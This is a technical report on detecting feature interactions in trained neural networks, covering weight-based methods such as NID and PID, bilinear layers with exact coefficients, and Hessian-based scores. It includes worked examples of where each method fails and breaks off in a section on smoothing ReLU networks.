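# Detecting feature interactions in trained neural networks, and how far the scores match what the network computes

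## What a feature interaction is

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and returns one or more numbers, such as a predicted house price. Each input is a feature, such as a column of a table, a word in a sentence or a patch of an image. Two features interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. The survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) gives the phrase "not good" as a simple example. The word "good" normally raises a sentiment score, but putting "not" in front of it reverses that effect, so the score can't be calculated by adding a fixed number of points for each word. Interaction detection is the search for pairs or larger groups of features that interact. This report covers detection in networks that have already been trained.

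Scientists look for interactions because they can reveal something about the world. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, found a strong interaction between time and location in bird counts from the United States, and traced it to an eye disease spreading slowly out of the Northeast. Insurers look for interactions to price policies accurately. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, describe a tariff in which the effect of a vehicle's age on claims varies by brand, so a formula with one surcharge for age and another for brand misprices some cars. Interactions can also make readable models more accurate. People can read a model that adds up one curve per feature, but such models predict less accurately than models with interactions. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with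 Pairwise Interactions*, proposed adding a few pairs of features to the readable model, which requires a way to select the pairs.

### A table with one changed cell

Gao and Sun illustrate the definition with two small tables of outputs, which differ in a single cell.

| | Additive: x₂ = 0 | Additive: x₂ = 1 | Effect of x₂ | Interaction: x₂ = 0 | Interaction: x₂ = 1 | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
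| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | 20 | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 130 | 60 |

On the left, every cell is 100 plus an amount that depends on x₁ (0, −10 or −30) and an amount that depends on x₂ (0 or 20). These amounts are the main effects, which can be nonlinear, as the one for x₁ is here. On the right, 130 replaces 90 in the last row. Raising x₂ now adds 60 in that row and 20 in the others, so no choice of row and column amounts can produce this table.

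The mixed difference measures the departure from additivity. It is the change in output from moving both inputs, minus the sum of the changes from moving each alone. From the cell with 100, moving x₁ to 3 changes the output by −30, and moving x₂ to 1 changes it by +20, for a sum of −10. Moving both changes the output by −10 in the additive table on the left and by +30 in the table on the right, so the mixed difference is 0 on the left and 40 on the right. It can also be written as f(both changed) − f(first changed) − f(second changed) + f(neither changed). *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* applies the same expression to the response rates of patients who receive both treatments, one of them, or neither.

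Sorokina and colleagues stress that feature interaction is different from correlation. Two features can interact even if they are statistically independent, and the effects of correlated features can still be additive.

### Pairs and larger groups

With more than two features, write r for all the rest. The pair x₁ and x₂ has no interaction in a function f if

f(x₁, x₂, r) = g(x₁, r) + h(x₂, r)

for some functions g and h, of which g ignores x₂ and h ignores x₁. Both may use the remaining features in any way. In an example from Sorokina and colleagues, sin(x₁ + x₂) + x₁x₃, the first feature interacts with each of the others, but x₂ and x₃ do not interact, because they never share a term.

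This condition is equivalent to the mixed-difference test. If f splits into g and h, each part cancels across the four corners, so the mixed difference is zero. Conversely, if the mixed difference is zero everywhere, then for any reference values a and b of the two features, f(x₁, x₂, r) = f(x₁, b, r) + f(a, x₂, r) − f(a, b, r). This is a split of the required kind because the first term does not depend on x₂ and the other two do not depend on x₁.

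To rule out an interaction between two features, their mixed difference must be zero everywhere. A test holds the other features at fixed values, called its context, and the mixed difference can be zero in one context but not in another. For the product x₁x₂x₃, the mixed difference of x₁ and x₂ is zero when x₃ is 0, but the two features interact at other values of x₃.

For a smooth function, dividing the mixed difference by the sizes of the two steps and letting the steps shrink to zero gives the mixed partial derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, the rate at which the slope along x₁ changes as x₂ changes. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define two features as interacting if the square of this derivative, averaged over the data, is greater than zero. For categorical features, they use finite differences instead.

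*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) defines interactions for groups of features of any size. A group interacts in f if f cannot be written as a sum of functions that each omit at least one feature in the group. For example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ interact if f cannot be written as g₁ + g₂ + g₃, where g₁ does not depend on x₁, g₂ does not depend on x₂ and g₃ does not depend on x₃. The paper's example, x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), contains a pairwise interaction, {1, 2}, and a three-way interaction, {2, 3, 4}.

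Under this definition, if three features interact, then each pair of them also interacts. If x₁ and x₂ did not interact, f would be the sum of a function that omits x₁ and a function that omits x₂. With the zero function as a third term that omits x₃, this sum has the form that a three-way interaction rules out. The converse is false. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, all three pairs interact, but there is no three-way interaction because each term leaves one feature out. Sorokina and colleagues use this rule to shorten the search by testing a triple only after finding that all three of its pairs interact. Even the number of pairs grows quickly, since p features form p(p − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten features and 1,225 for fifty.

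Statistical tests for interactions long predate deep networks. Ronald Fisher's two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which the survey by Tsang and colleagues dates to 1925, sorts observations by two factors and checks whether the group means depart from a row-plus-column pattern by more than chance would explain. Additive Groves, a method by Sorokina and colleagues, works from the formal definition instead. It trains one ensemble of decision trees without restriction and a second in which no single tree may use both features of the pair, so their effects can only add up. If the second ensemble's error on new data exceeds the first's by more than three standard deviations of the first's error, the method counts the pair as interacting. It needs another training run for every candidate pair.

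### The answer depends on the output scale

The function exp(x₁ + x₂) has an interaction between x₁ and x₂. As each feature goes from 0 to 1, the mixed difference is e² − 2e + 1, about 2.95. The function's logarithm is x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction. Taking the logarithm changes only the scale of the output, so whether two features interact can depend on that scale.

In epidemiology, whether a treatment's effect differs between groups can depend on the scale used to measure it. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives the example of a treatment that raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The effect is 5 in both groups when measured as a difference, but as a ratio it is 2 in the first group and 1.33 in the second. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, when both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one must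 vary with the other on at least one of these two scales.

For a classifier, the output scale is usually either probabilities or logits. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, and many networks compute logits first and convert them to probabilities in a last step. If each of two features adds 2 to the logit regardless of the other, they don't interact on the logit scale, but they can still interact on the probability scale. From a starting logit of −4, the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.12 with either feature alone and to 0.50 with both, a mixed difference of +0.28. From a starting logit of 0, it rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with either feature alone and to 0.98 with both, a mixed difference of −0.28. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on the starting logit. With several classes, the conversion is the softmax function, and *From Garbage to Gold* (2026) attributes the same effect to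 its denominator, which all classes share.

Authors disagree about which scale to use. Gao and Sun measure interactions on the logit scale, or on the log-rate scale for count data, while Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, measures them in probabilities. Two methods can give different results for the same pair of features only because they use different scales. An interaction remains under any increasing change of scale if a feature raises the output in one context and lowers it in another. *Annual Research Review*, an article on neurodevelopmental disorders, identifies this reversal as the exception to scale dependence.

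### How a network creates interactions

A feedforward network passes its features through a series of layers made up of hidden units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The most common choice is the ReLU, max(0, total), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the unit values in the last hidden layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the data.

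Without the nonlinear step, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum of the features, which is additive. The ReLU breaks additivity because one feature can determine whether another has any effect. For example, suppose a unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) and each feature is −1 or 1. The unit returns 2 when both features are 1 and 0 in the other three cases, so the mixed difference is 2. The mixed derivative doesn't capture this interaction because a ReLU unit is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero on each piece and undefined where the pieces meet. The derivative definition therefore doesn't carry over to ReLU networks without modification.

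Tsang, Cheng and Liu proved that features can interact in the output only if they all feed into at least one common hidden unit, directly or through earlier layers. Otherwise, every unit in the last hidden layer would lack at least one of the features, so the output would be a sum of functions that each omit a feature, which means the features don't interact. In practice, this condition rules out very few interactions, because almost every weight in an ordinary trained network is nonzero and every feature reaches every unit. Methods that detect interactions from the weights therefore have to measure how large the connections are.

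### Rule, function and mechanism

An interaction score can describe any of three things, and it can be right about one but wrong about another. The data-generating function is the true rule behind the training data, which researchers know only when they generated the data themselves. The fitted function is the trained network's mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of its internal structure. The internal computation is the sequence of steps by which the weights and hidden units produce that mapping.

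A fitted function can contain interactions that the data-generating function lacks. Suppose the true function is x₁², and x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁ in the data. A network that learns x₁x₂ instead predicts almost perfectly. A method that reports this pair describes the network correctly, even though the true function has no such interaction. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial spurious interactions when features are strongly correlated. Spurious interactions can also appear without correlation. Gao and Sun observe that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair because it also fits noise. In *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026), standard networks spread interaction strength beyond the one true pair in a synthetic formula.

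The internal computation can contain interactions that the fitted function lacks. Tsang, Cheng and Liu give the example of two hidden units, which with weights of 1 reads

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + x₂.

Two hidden units can each mix the same two features, and subtracting one unit from the other can remove the mixture. "Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights" describes exact cancellation as highly unlikely in a trained network, and that seems right. But there is no reason to think partial cancellation is unlikely, and it is enough to make the interaction look stronger in the hidden units than it is in the output.

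A network's hidden layers can mix variables that don't interact in the rule it learned. Tsang (2020), in *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery*, trained a network on data from x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, where x₁ interacts only with x₂, and x₃ only with x₄. The first hidden layer tended to keep the two pairs separate, but the second mixed them. Someone who inferred the interactions from the second layer would put all four variables in one group.

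### Finding an interaction and dividing credit

Detection identifies features that have a non-additive joint effect, while attribution measures how much of a particular prediction each feature or group of features accounts for. A group's interaction score and its attribution can have opposite signs. Tsang uses the words "bad" and "awful" as an example; the numbers here are invented. Suppose a sentiment model scores a neutral sentence at 0, the sentence with either word at −3, and the sentence with both at −4. The second word lowers the score by 1 instead of 3, so the mixed difference is −4 + 3 + 3 = +2. The two words together still lower the score by 4, but a reader who saw "+2" beside them would conclude that they made the review more favourable.

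*How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) treats non-additivity as usable for detecting interactions but uninterpretable as attribution. Its method, Archipelago, therefore has separate parts for the two tasks, which *H-Sets* (2026) describes in a comparison on image classifiers. ArchDetect finds groups of interacting features. ArchAttribute then scores each group by taking the network's output when only that group is present and subtracting the output when every feature is at its baseline, the value that stands in for an absent feature.

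Attribution scores for single features can also hide an interaction. For x₁x₂ + 0.5x₃, with all three features at 1 and baselines of 0, a method that divides the product evenly gives each feature 0.5. But x₃ adds 0.5 regardless of the other features, while x₁ and x₂ add nothing if either is 0. Oh notes more generally that features with similar attribution scores can play entirely different roles.

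### Reading the results of a detector

Most detectors give every pair of features an interaction strength and rank the pairs by it. Each method defines strength differently, so researchers compare the rankings rather than the raw numbers. They usually summarize a ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen interacting pair scores above a randomly chosen non-interacting pair. An AUC of 1 means that every interacting pair outranks every non-interacting pair, and random guessing gives about 0.5. In synthetic tests by Tsang, Cheng and Liu, Additive Groves scored 1 on one formula, and ANOVA scored 0.468 on another.

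A method with a high AUC can still report a poor list of pairs. Suppose that 10 of the 1,225 pairs among fifty features are true and the AUC is 0.99. An average true pair then has about 12 false pairs ranked above it, because there are 1,215 false pairs. The false discovery proportion is the share of reported pairs that are false. If a method reports 20 pairs and 5 are false, the proportion is 0.25. Its expected value over repeated data sets is the false discovery rate. An empty list counts as zero, so a method can score perfectly by reporting nothing, and the score therefore has to be reported with the share of true pairs found.

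Both measures also require a standard for which pairs count as true interactions. Most synthetic tests use the pairs that interact in the data-generating function. Gao and Sun instead count a pair as false if a model trained by the same algorithm on independent data does not learn the interaction again at a meaningful strength. By that standard, an interaction absent from the data-generating function still counts as true if every training run produces it because the two features are correlated.

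## Reading interactions from the weights

Neural Interaction Detection (NID) scores interactions between two or more features using only a trained network's weights. Tsang and colleagues based it on their proof that interacting features must share a hidden unit. The score combines the weights a hidden unit gives to the features with the effect the unit can have on the output.

To keep the search fast, Tsang and colleagues look for interactions only at units in the first hidden layer. They justify this limit with test results rather than a proof. Their network for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ offers some further support, because it mixed the two pairs mainly in its second layer.

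### Scoring a pair

To find how much a first-layer unit can affect the output, NID takes every path from the unit to the output, multiplies the absolute weights along each path and adds up the products. The influences of all first-layer units together are

z = |w|ᵀ · |W⁽ᴸ⁾| · … · |W⁽²⁾|,

where L is the number of hidden layers, W⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the weights leading into layer k, and w holds the weights from the last hidden layer to the output.

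This influence is an upper bound on the size of the unit's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the unit's value. The gradient is also a sum over paths, but each path's product keeps its sign and includes the slope of every ReLU on the path, which is 0 or 1. Dropping the signs and setting every slope to 1 cannot reduce the size of the total.

For example, suppose unit A feeds units B and C in the second layer with weights 0.5 and −1, and B and C feed the output with weights 2 and 0.3. The influence of A is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3. The gradient of the output with respect to A is 1 when only B is active, −0.3 when only C is active and 0.7 when both are, so it never reaches the bound of 1.3.

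NID then multiplies the unit's influence by the smaller of the two absolute weights connecting the pair to the unit. If A's weights are 0.9 for x₁, 0.2 for x₂ and −0.6 for x₃, the strength of {1, 3} at A is 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78. The strengths of {1, 2} and {2, 3} are both 1.3 × 0.2 = 0.26.

Tsang and colleagues chose the minimum from six kinds of average. They required the strength to be zero when either weight is zero, because the unit then can't combine the two features. They also required that the strength never fall as a weight grows, and that it respond less to growth in a weight that is already large. The maximum, the root mean square and the arithmetic mean stay positive when only one weight is zero, so the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum remained. In a trial on synthetic data, the minimum ranked more correct groups ahead of the first false one than any other average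 tested.

A calculation for a single unit also supports the minimum. Tsang and colleagues approximated max(0, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) by the best-fitting quadratic for features between −1 and 1, and worked out the coefficient of x₁x₂. With m for the smaller absolute weight and M for the larger, its size is

¾ · (1 − m²/5M²) · m.

The factor in front of the last m always lies between 0.6 and 0.75, so the coefficient is nearly proportional to the minimum. But the calculation assumes a unit without a bias, and NID's formula ignores biases. With features between −1 and 1, the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 5) always computes x₁ + x₂ + 5, which is additive, yet NID gives it the same strength as max(0, x₁ + x₂).

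A pair's final strength is the sum of its strengths at all the first-layer units. Suppose the network has one other first-layer unit, D, with an influence of 2 and weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.4 on the three features. D adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to {2, 3}, raising it to 1.06, ahead of {1, 3} at 0.78. These comparisons only make sense if the features are on a common scale. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres, for example, makes its weights a hundred times smaller for the same function.

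### Larger groups and the cutoff

The same formula applies to a group of any size, with the minimum taken over the absolute weights of all features in the group. Scoring every group would take too long, so at each unit NID sorts the features by absolute weight and takes only the top two, the top three and so on as candidates. Unit A gives {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, while D gives {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, the latter with a strength of zero. With 30 features and 140 first-layer units, there are at most 4,060 candidates out of more than a billion possible groups.

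Adding a feature to a group can't raise the minimum, so a triple never scores higher than the pairs inside it at any one unit, but its total across units can be higher. For example, three units might each have an influence of 1 and give x₁, x₂ and x₃ the weights 1, 0.9 and 0.8, in an order that rotates from unit to unit. Each pair is then a candidate at only one unit, where it scores 0.9, while the triple is a candidate at all three and scores 0.8 at each, for a total of 2.4. NID then drops the pairs as redundant.

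That outcome is correct for a true three-way interaction but wrong for x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which has only pairwise interactions. Tsang and colleagues report that NID often mistakes such linked pairs for a single larger interaction, though it often ranks the pairs perfectly when it scores only pairs. They do not establish whether the ranking merges the pairs or the network itself approximates them with a larger interaction.

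Tsang and colleagues decide how many of the ranked groups of features to keep by training an additive model with a small network for each feature and another for each of the top K groups. They raise K until the model predicts validation data as well as the original network does. On California house prices, two groups closed 99% of the gap between a model without interactions and the full network, and the top group was longitude and latitude. On a task of telling the letters A–M from N–Z, a single group of all 16 features closed the gap.

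The cutoff checks whether the listed groups are enough for good predictions. It can't detect a group that is too large, because a network given a large group of features can fit anything that networks given subsets of that group can. The 16-feature group is an extreme case, since a network given every feature is as unrestricted as the original.

### The ten-formula test

Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten formulas, F1 to F10, which later papers have reused. Each formula takes up to ten features and combines products, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and other terms. For each one, they generated 30,000 data points, used a third of them for training, and trained ReLU networks with hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units. They then ranked all 45 feature pairs. A pair counts as true if both features belong to the same interacting group in the formula, so the test compares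 the ranking with the function that generated the data.

The table compares the AUC of NID on two kinds of network with that of Additive Groves, a tree-based method. The first is an ordinary feedforward network. The second adds a small separate network for each feature and sums all the outputs, so that the small networks can capture the main effects.

| Formula | Interacting groups | Additive Groves | NID, ordinary network | NID, with one-feature networks |
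|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | {1,2,3}, {3,5}, {2,7}, {7,8,9,10} | 1 | 0.970 | 0.995 |
| F2 | as F1 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F3 | {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {4,5,7,8} | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
| F4 | as F3, and {1,4} | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| F5 | {1,2,3}, {4,5}, {6,7}, {8,9,10} | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| F6 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6,8}, {8,9,10} | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| F7 | {1,2}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,6,7,8}, {7,9} | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
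| F8 | {1,2}, {3,5,6}, {3,4,5,7}, {7,8,9} | 0.937 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| F9 | {1,2,3,4,5}, {5,6}, {6,7,8}, {9,10} | 0.808 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| F10 | {1,2}, {3,5,7}, {4,5}, {7,9} | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Average | | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

NID averages 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Additive Groves. The older statistical methods in the comparison did worse, with ANOVA at 0.72. But NID's lead over Additive Groves comes largely from F5. Without that formula, the version of NID with one-feature networks averages 0.91 and Additive Groves 0.90. The choice of the minimum also came from a trial on these same ten formulas, which may raise NID's average slightly. NID has a clearer advantage in speed. In the tests on larger groups, it ran orders of magnitude faster than Additive Groves, with rankings of similar quality.

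The one-feature networks raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.85 on F2 and from 0.85 to 0.996 on F4. Both formulas contain main effects, such as the arcsine of 0.5x₄ in F2. An ordinary network tends to fit such a curve with units that also take other features as input, and NID then scores these shared units as interactions. A separate network for x₄ can fit the curve without them.

On F6 the same addition lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70. This formula contains the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), in which all three features interact. When one of them is close to −1 or 1, the term is close to a constant plus ½x₈² + ½x₉² + ½x₁₀², which is a sum of main effects. Tsang and colleagues plotted the one-feature networks and found these parabolas. The main network had little left to learn about the three features, and NID gave their pairs weak or negligible strengths. This lowers the AUC because the data-generating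 function contains the interactions. If the network learned little more than the parabolas, the low strengths are still correct for the function it fitted.

Larger problems gave mixed results. With 1,000 features and 950 true pairs, NID reached an AUC of 0.984. Because there are nearly half a million pairs, an average true pair still ranked below about 8,000 false ones. In a test with 200 features and interactions of up to five features, NID found 21% of the true pairs, and 90% of the pairs it reported were correct. Shooter, a logistic regression method that searches for products of features, found all the true pairs, and 87.5% of the pairs it reported were correct. The data contained exactly the products that Shooter assumes, while NID proposes nested interactions at each unit and misses those that don't follow this pattern.

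Researchers also apply NID to data with no known formula to check its scores against. *Are gene-by-environment interactions leveraged in multi-modality neural networks for breast cancer prediction?* (2024) used NID to score all 59,340 pairs among 345 genetic and non-genetic features.

### Two ways the score can fail

In the earlier example of cancelling units, max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + x₂, each unit has an influence of 1 and a smallest absolute incoming weight of 1. NID therefore gives the pair (x₁, x₂) a strength of 2, although the function has no interaction. The single unit max(0, x₁ + x₂) does have an interaction, but NID gives it a strength of only 1. NID takes absolute values, which removes the minus sign that makes the two units cancel.

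Units that cancel each other out can raise the interaction strength without limit. Adding two copies of max(0, x₁ + x₂) to a network with one hidden layer, with outgoing weights of 500 and −500, raises the strength for x₁ and x₂ by 1,000 but leaves the output unchanged for every input. A high strength on its own therefore doesn't establish that the fitted function contains an interaction.

NID can also miss an interaction completely. Suppose one first-layer unit computes h₁ = max(0, x₁), another computes h₂ = max(0, x₂), and a second-layer unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1). For features that are 0 or 1, the output is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the mixed difference is 1. But no first-layer unit reads both features, so the smaller of their two weights is 0 at every unit, and NID gives the interaction a strength of 0. The common unit required by the proof by Tsang and colleagues does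 exist, but it is in the second layer, which NID doesn't examine. They list later layers as future work. Weights of exactly 0 are rare in trained networks, so NID would usually give such an interaction too low a strength.

Training with an L1 penalty partly solves the problem of cancelling units. Tsang and colleagues use this penalty, which adds to the training error an amount proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Two units that cancel each other raise the penalty without improving the predictions, so training shrinks their weights.

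The answer doesn't cover the additive function x₁ + x₂, for which the mixed wiring is actually cheaper. The two units above have four incoming and two outgoing weights of size 1, a total of 6. Keeping the features apart takes four units,

max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂),

with eight weights of size 1. Rescaling every unit to make the totals as small as possible gives about 5.7 and 8, so the order stays the same. An L1 penalty can therefore push a network towards sharing units between features that don't interact. The one-feature networks help here because Tsang and colleagues leave them out of the penalty, so a main effect costs less there.

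Sparsity may also matter less to the results than this reply implies. When Tsang and colleagues compared penalties on larger data sets, L1 and L2 gave the same average AUC, 0.94, even though an L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, rarely makes any of them exactly zero. The reply also doesn't help someone who is given a network already trained without a penalty.

Too large a penalty also causes errors. In *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary networks on the ten formulas with an L1 penalty, then made the penalty ten times larger. NID's average AUC fell from 0.951 to 0.876, and its AUC on F6 fell from 0.999 to 0.740. They found first-layer units that each depended mainly on one of x₈, x₉ and x₁₀, and concluded that the network had replaced the interaction with main effects. This is plausible, given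 the parabolas that Tsang and colleagues found, but first-layer weights can't confirm it. A network could also compute the three squares separately in the first layer and combine them under the square root in the second, an arrangement that NID misses.

### Following connections as a threshold falls

Liu and colleagues proposed another way to read the weights, Persistence Interaction Detection (PID). It is based on persistent homology, a branch of topology that measures how long a connected structure lasts as a threshold changes. PID divides every absolute weight by the largest one in the network, then lowers a threshold from 1 towards 0. A connection appears when the threshold reaches its scaled weight, so strong connections appear first.

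PID records the group of features connected to each first-layer unit once the unit has a path to the output. A group is "born" when its last feature connects or the path is complete, whichever is later, and "dies" when another feature connects. The difference between the thresholds at birth and death is the group's persistence. For each group, PID sums the squared persistence over all first-layer units. A pair's strength is the total for all groups that contain it.

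Suppose a unit gives weights of 0.9 to x₁, 0.7 to x₂ and 0.2 to x₃, and the weakest connection on its best path to the output is 0.8. At a threshold of 0.8, x₁ connects to the output through the unit. At 0.7, x₂ joins and the group {1, 2} forms. The group lasts until x₃ joins at 0.2, so its persistence is 0.5 and the unit adds 0.25 to its strength. If the weight of x₃ were 0.69, the persistence of {1, 2} would be only 0.01, and most of the strength would go to larger groups. In NID, the weight of x₃ does not affect the strength of {1, 2}.

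On identical networks, PID's average AUC over the ten formulas was 0.957 and NID's was 0.951. With the tenfold penalty, the averages were 0.885 and 0.876. PID led in both cases, but by less than 0.01. NID scored 0.92 on ordinary networks in the original tests and 0.951 here, so how the networks were trained made more difference than the choice of method.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the detected groups improve another model's predictions. They turned the top ten groups into new features and gave them to a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. On data about employees' access requests at Amazon, the AUC was 0.838 without new features, 0.832 with NID's groups and 0.846 with PID's. On the other four data sets, the gains from PID's groups were less than 0.01. These tests measure whether a group is useful to a random forest, which is weak evidence about whether its features interact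 in the network.

PID has a stability theorem. If no normalized weight changes by more than δ, the strength of any group found both before and after the change moves by at most a constant times δ. For a network with 64 first-layer units, the constant in the proof is 768. In a test on such a network, a change of 0.001 moved the strength by 0.09, well below the bound of 0.77. The theorem covers small changes to one set of weights, such as those from an extra pass through the training data. Two networks trained from different starting points can have entirely different weights, so the theorem is of little use for comparing them.

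PID shares both of NID's failures. It also uses absolute weights, so units that cancel each other still produce a positive strength. It can start from a later layer, but the tests on the ten formulas started from the first, where it misses interactions that form in the second. PID also has a weakness that NID lacks, which is that its strengths can change when the network's function does not. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. NID's strengths stay the same because the two changes cancel in the product, but PID's can change because it compares individual weights with a threshold.

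### Layers with exact coefficients

Both methods estimate interactions because a ReLU unit has no fixed interaction coefficient. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies bilinear layers, which do have fixed interaction coefficients. Each hidden unit in these layers multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, with no ReLU or other nonlinear activation function, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of these products.

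Consider a unit that computes

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂².

The squares are main effects, and the coefficient 5 is the whole interaction. If both features rise by 1, the mixed difference is 5 from any starting point and in any context. In general, if a unit has weights w₁ and w₂ in one sum and v₁ and v₂ in the other, it contributes w₁v₂ + w₂v₁, multiplied by its outgoing weight, to the coefficient of x₁x₂. Adding these signed contributions over all units gives the layer's exact coefficient. Units that cancel in the output also cancel in the coefficient, so this calculation avoids the false positives that affect NID and PID. Biases in the two sums add only linear terms and a constant.

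*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) points out that two bilinear layers can have different weights and still compute the same quadratic function. Adding the two contributions for each pair of inputs, w₁v₂ and w₂v₁, into one coefficient removes this difference, so the coefficients describe the layer's fitted function whichever weights produce it.

A list of coefficients is hard to read when there are many inputs, and even a 28 by 28 pixel image has 306,936 pairs of pixels. Pearce and colleagues arrange the coefficients for one output in a matrix and break it into eigenvectors, which rewrites the output as a sum of terms λ(v · x)². Each v is a pattern of weights over the inputs, and λ sets the sign and scale of its contribution. In image classifiers with a single bilinear layer, a few patterns accounted for nearly all the accuracy.

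They also tried the method on a task with a known rule, in which a network was trained to output "true" for images similar to a particular handwritten 1 or to its photographic negative. The weights yielded one dominant pattern, which computed this similarity. In this case, the coefficients matched both the function that generated the data and the function the network learned. Smaller patterns appeared to come from overfitting, and they disappeared when the researchers used stronger regularization.

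In a language model with several layers, the coefficients remain exact only within a layer. Pearce and colleagues examined a six-layer model trained on short children's stories and found a set of interactions that handles phrases such as "not bad". One internal signal, which raises the probability of positive words, became active when a negation and a negative sentiment were both present, but either alone had little effect. Predictions from two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the signal's strength. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

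The inputs in that example are directions in the model's internal activations, not words. The researchers found these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few active components. So although the coefficients come from the weights, the directions they relate were learned from data. Each direction can depend on many words through the earlier layers, so a coefficient between two directions is not an interaction strength between two words.

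When bilinear layers are stacked, the formula for the output in terms of the original inputs grows quickly. One layer gives products of two inputs, two layers give products of up to four, and six give products of up to 64. With more than one layer, the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ can depend on the other inputs, so one number per pair no longer describes it. The whole stack still has an exact formula, but a plain table of all fourfold products of 784 pixels would have about 378 billion entries for each output. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues store the formula layer by layer instead. This lets them compare two whole models exactly, but it doesn't produce a readable list of interacting inputs. The exact comparison also requires replacing standard attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words, with a version built only from multiplication and addition.

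The main practical obstacle is that few networks use bilinear layers. Most current language models use gated layers, which also multiply two weighted sums but first pass one of them through a nonlinear function. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that no exact table of coefficients exists for a gated layer, and that using bilinear layers normally requires training a model from scratch. Bilinear layers appear to reduce accuracy only slightly. Pearce and colleagues compared six-layer models and found a prediction loss of 1.337 for the bilinear version, against 1.321 for a common gated version trained on the same amount of data. The difference almost vanished with equal training time. They also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing the nonlinear function during further training. After 400 million more tokens (words or pieces of words),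 its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of the same model trained further without the change. The coefficients would describe the converted model, which no longer computes quite the same function as the original.

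## Measuring interactions with second derivatives

In a bilinear layer, the mixed partial derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ equals the coefficient of x₁x₂ and is the same at every input. In other smooth networks, its value changes from one input to the next. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives at one input, and its entry for a pair of features can serve as a local interaction score. Unlike NID's strengths, this entry depends only on the fitted function, so hidden units that cancel each other add nothing to it. According to the survey by Tsang and colleagues, researchers proposed mixed derivatives for logit and probit models in 2003 and for shallow sigmoid networks in 2006.

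A Hessian entry can miss an interaction where the network's output has levelled off, or saturated. Suppose a network computes σ(40x₁ + 40x₂ − 60), where the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If each feature is either 0 or 1, the output is almost 1 when both are 1 and almost 0 otherwise, so the mixed difference is about 1. But all four possible inputs lie on flat parts of the function, where the mixed derivative is below 0.000004. The derivative is large only near x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, where there are no data. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, found the same problem in a network that gives a high output when exactly one of two features is on.

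### Smoothing a ReLU network

Since the Hessian entries of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, Janizek and colleagues replace every ReLU in the trained network with a softplus function,

(1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz)),

where z is the unit's total and β sets how sharply the function bends. The gap between the two functions is largest at z = 0, where it is 0.69/β. The replacement needs no retraining, and networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh don't need it at all.

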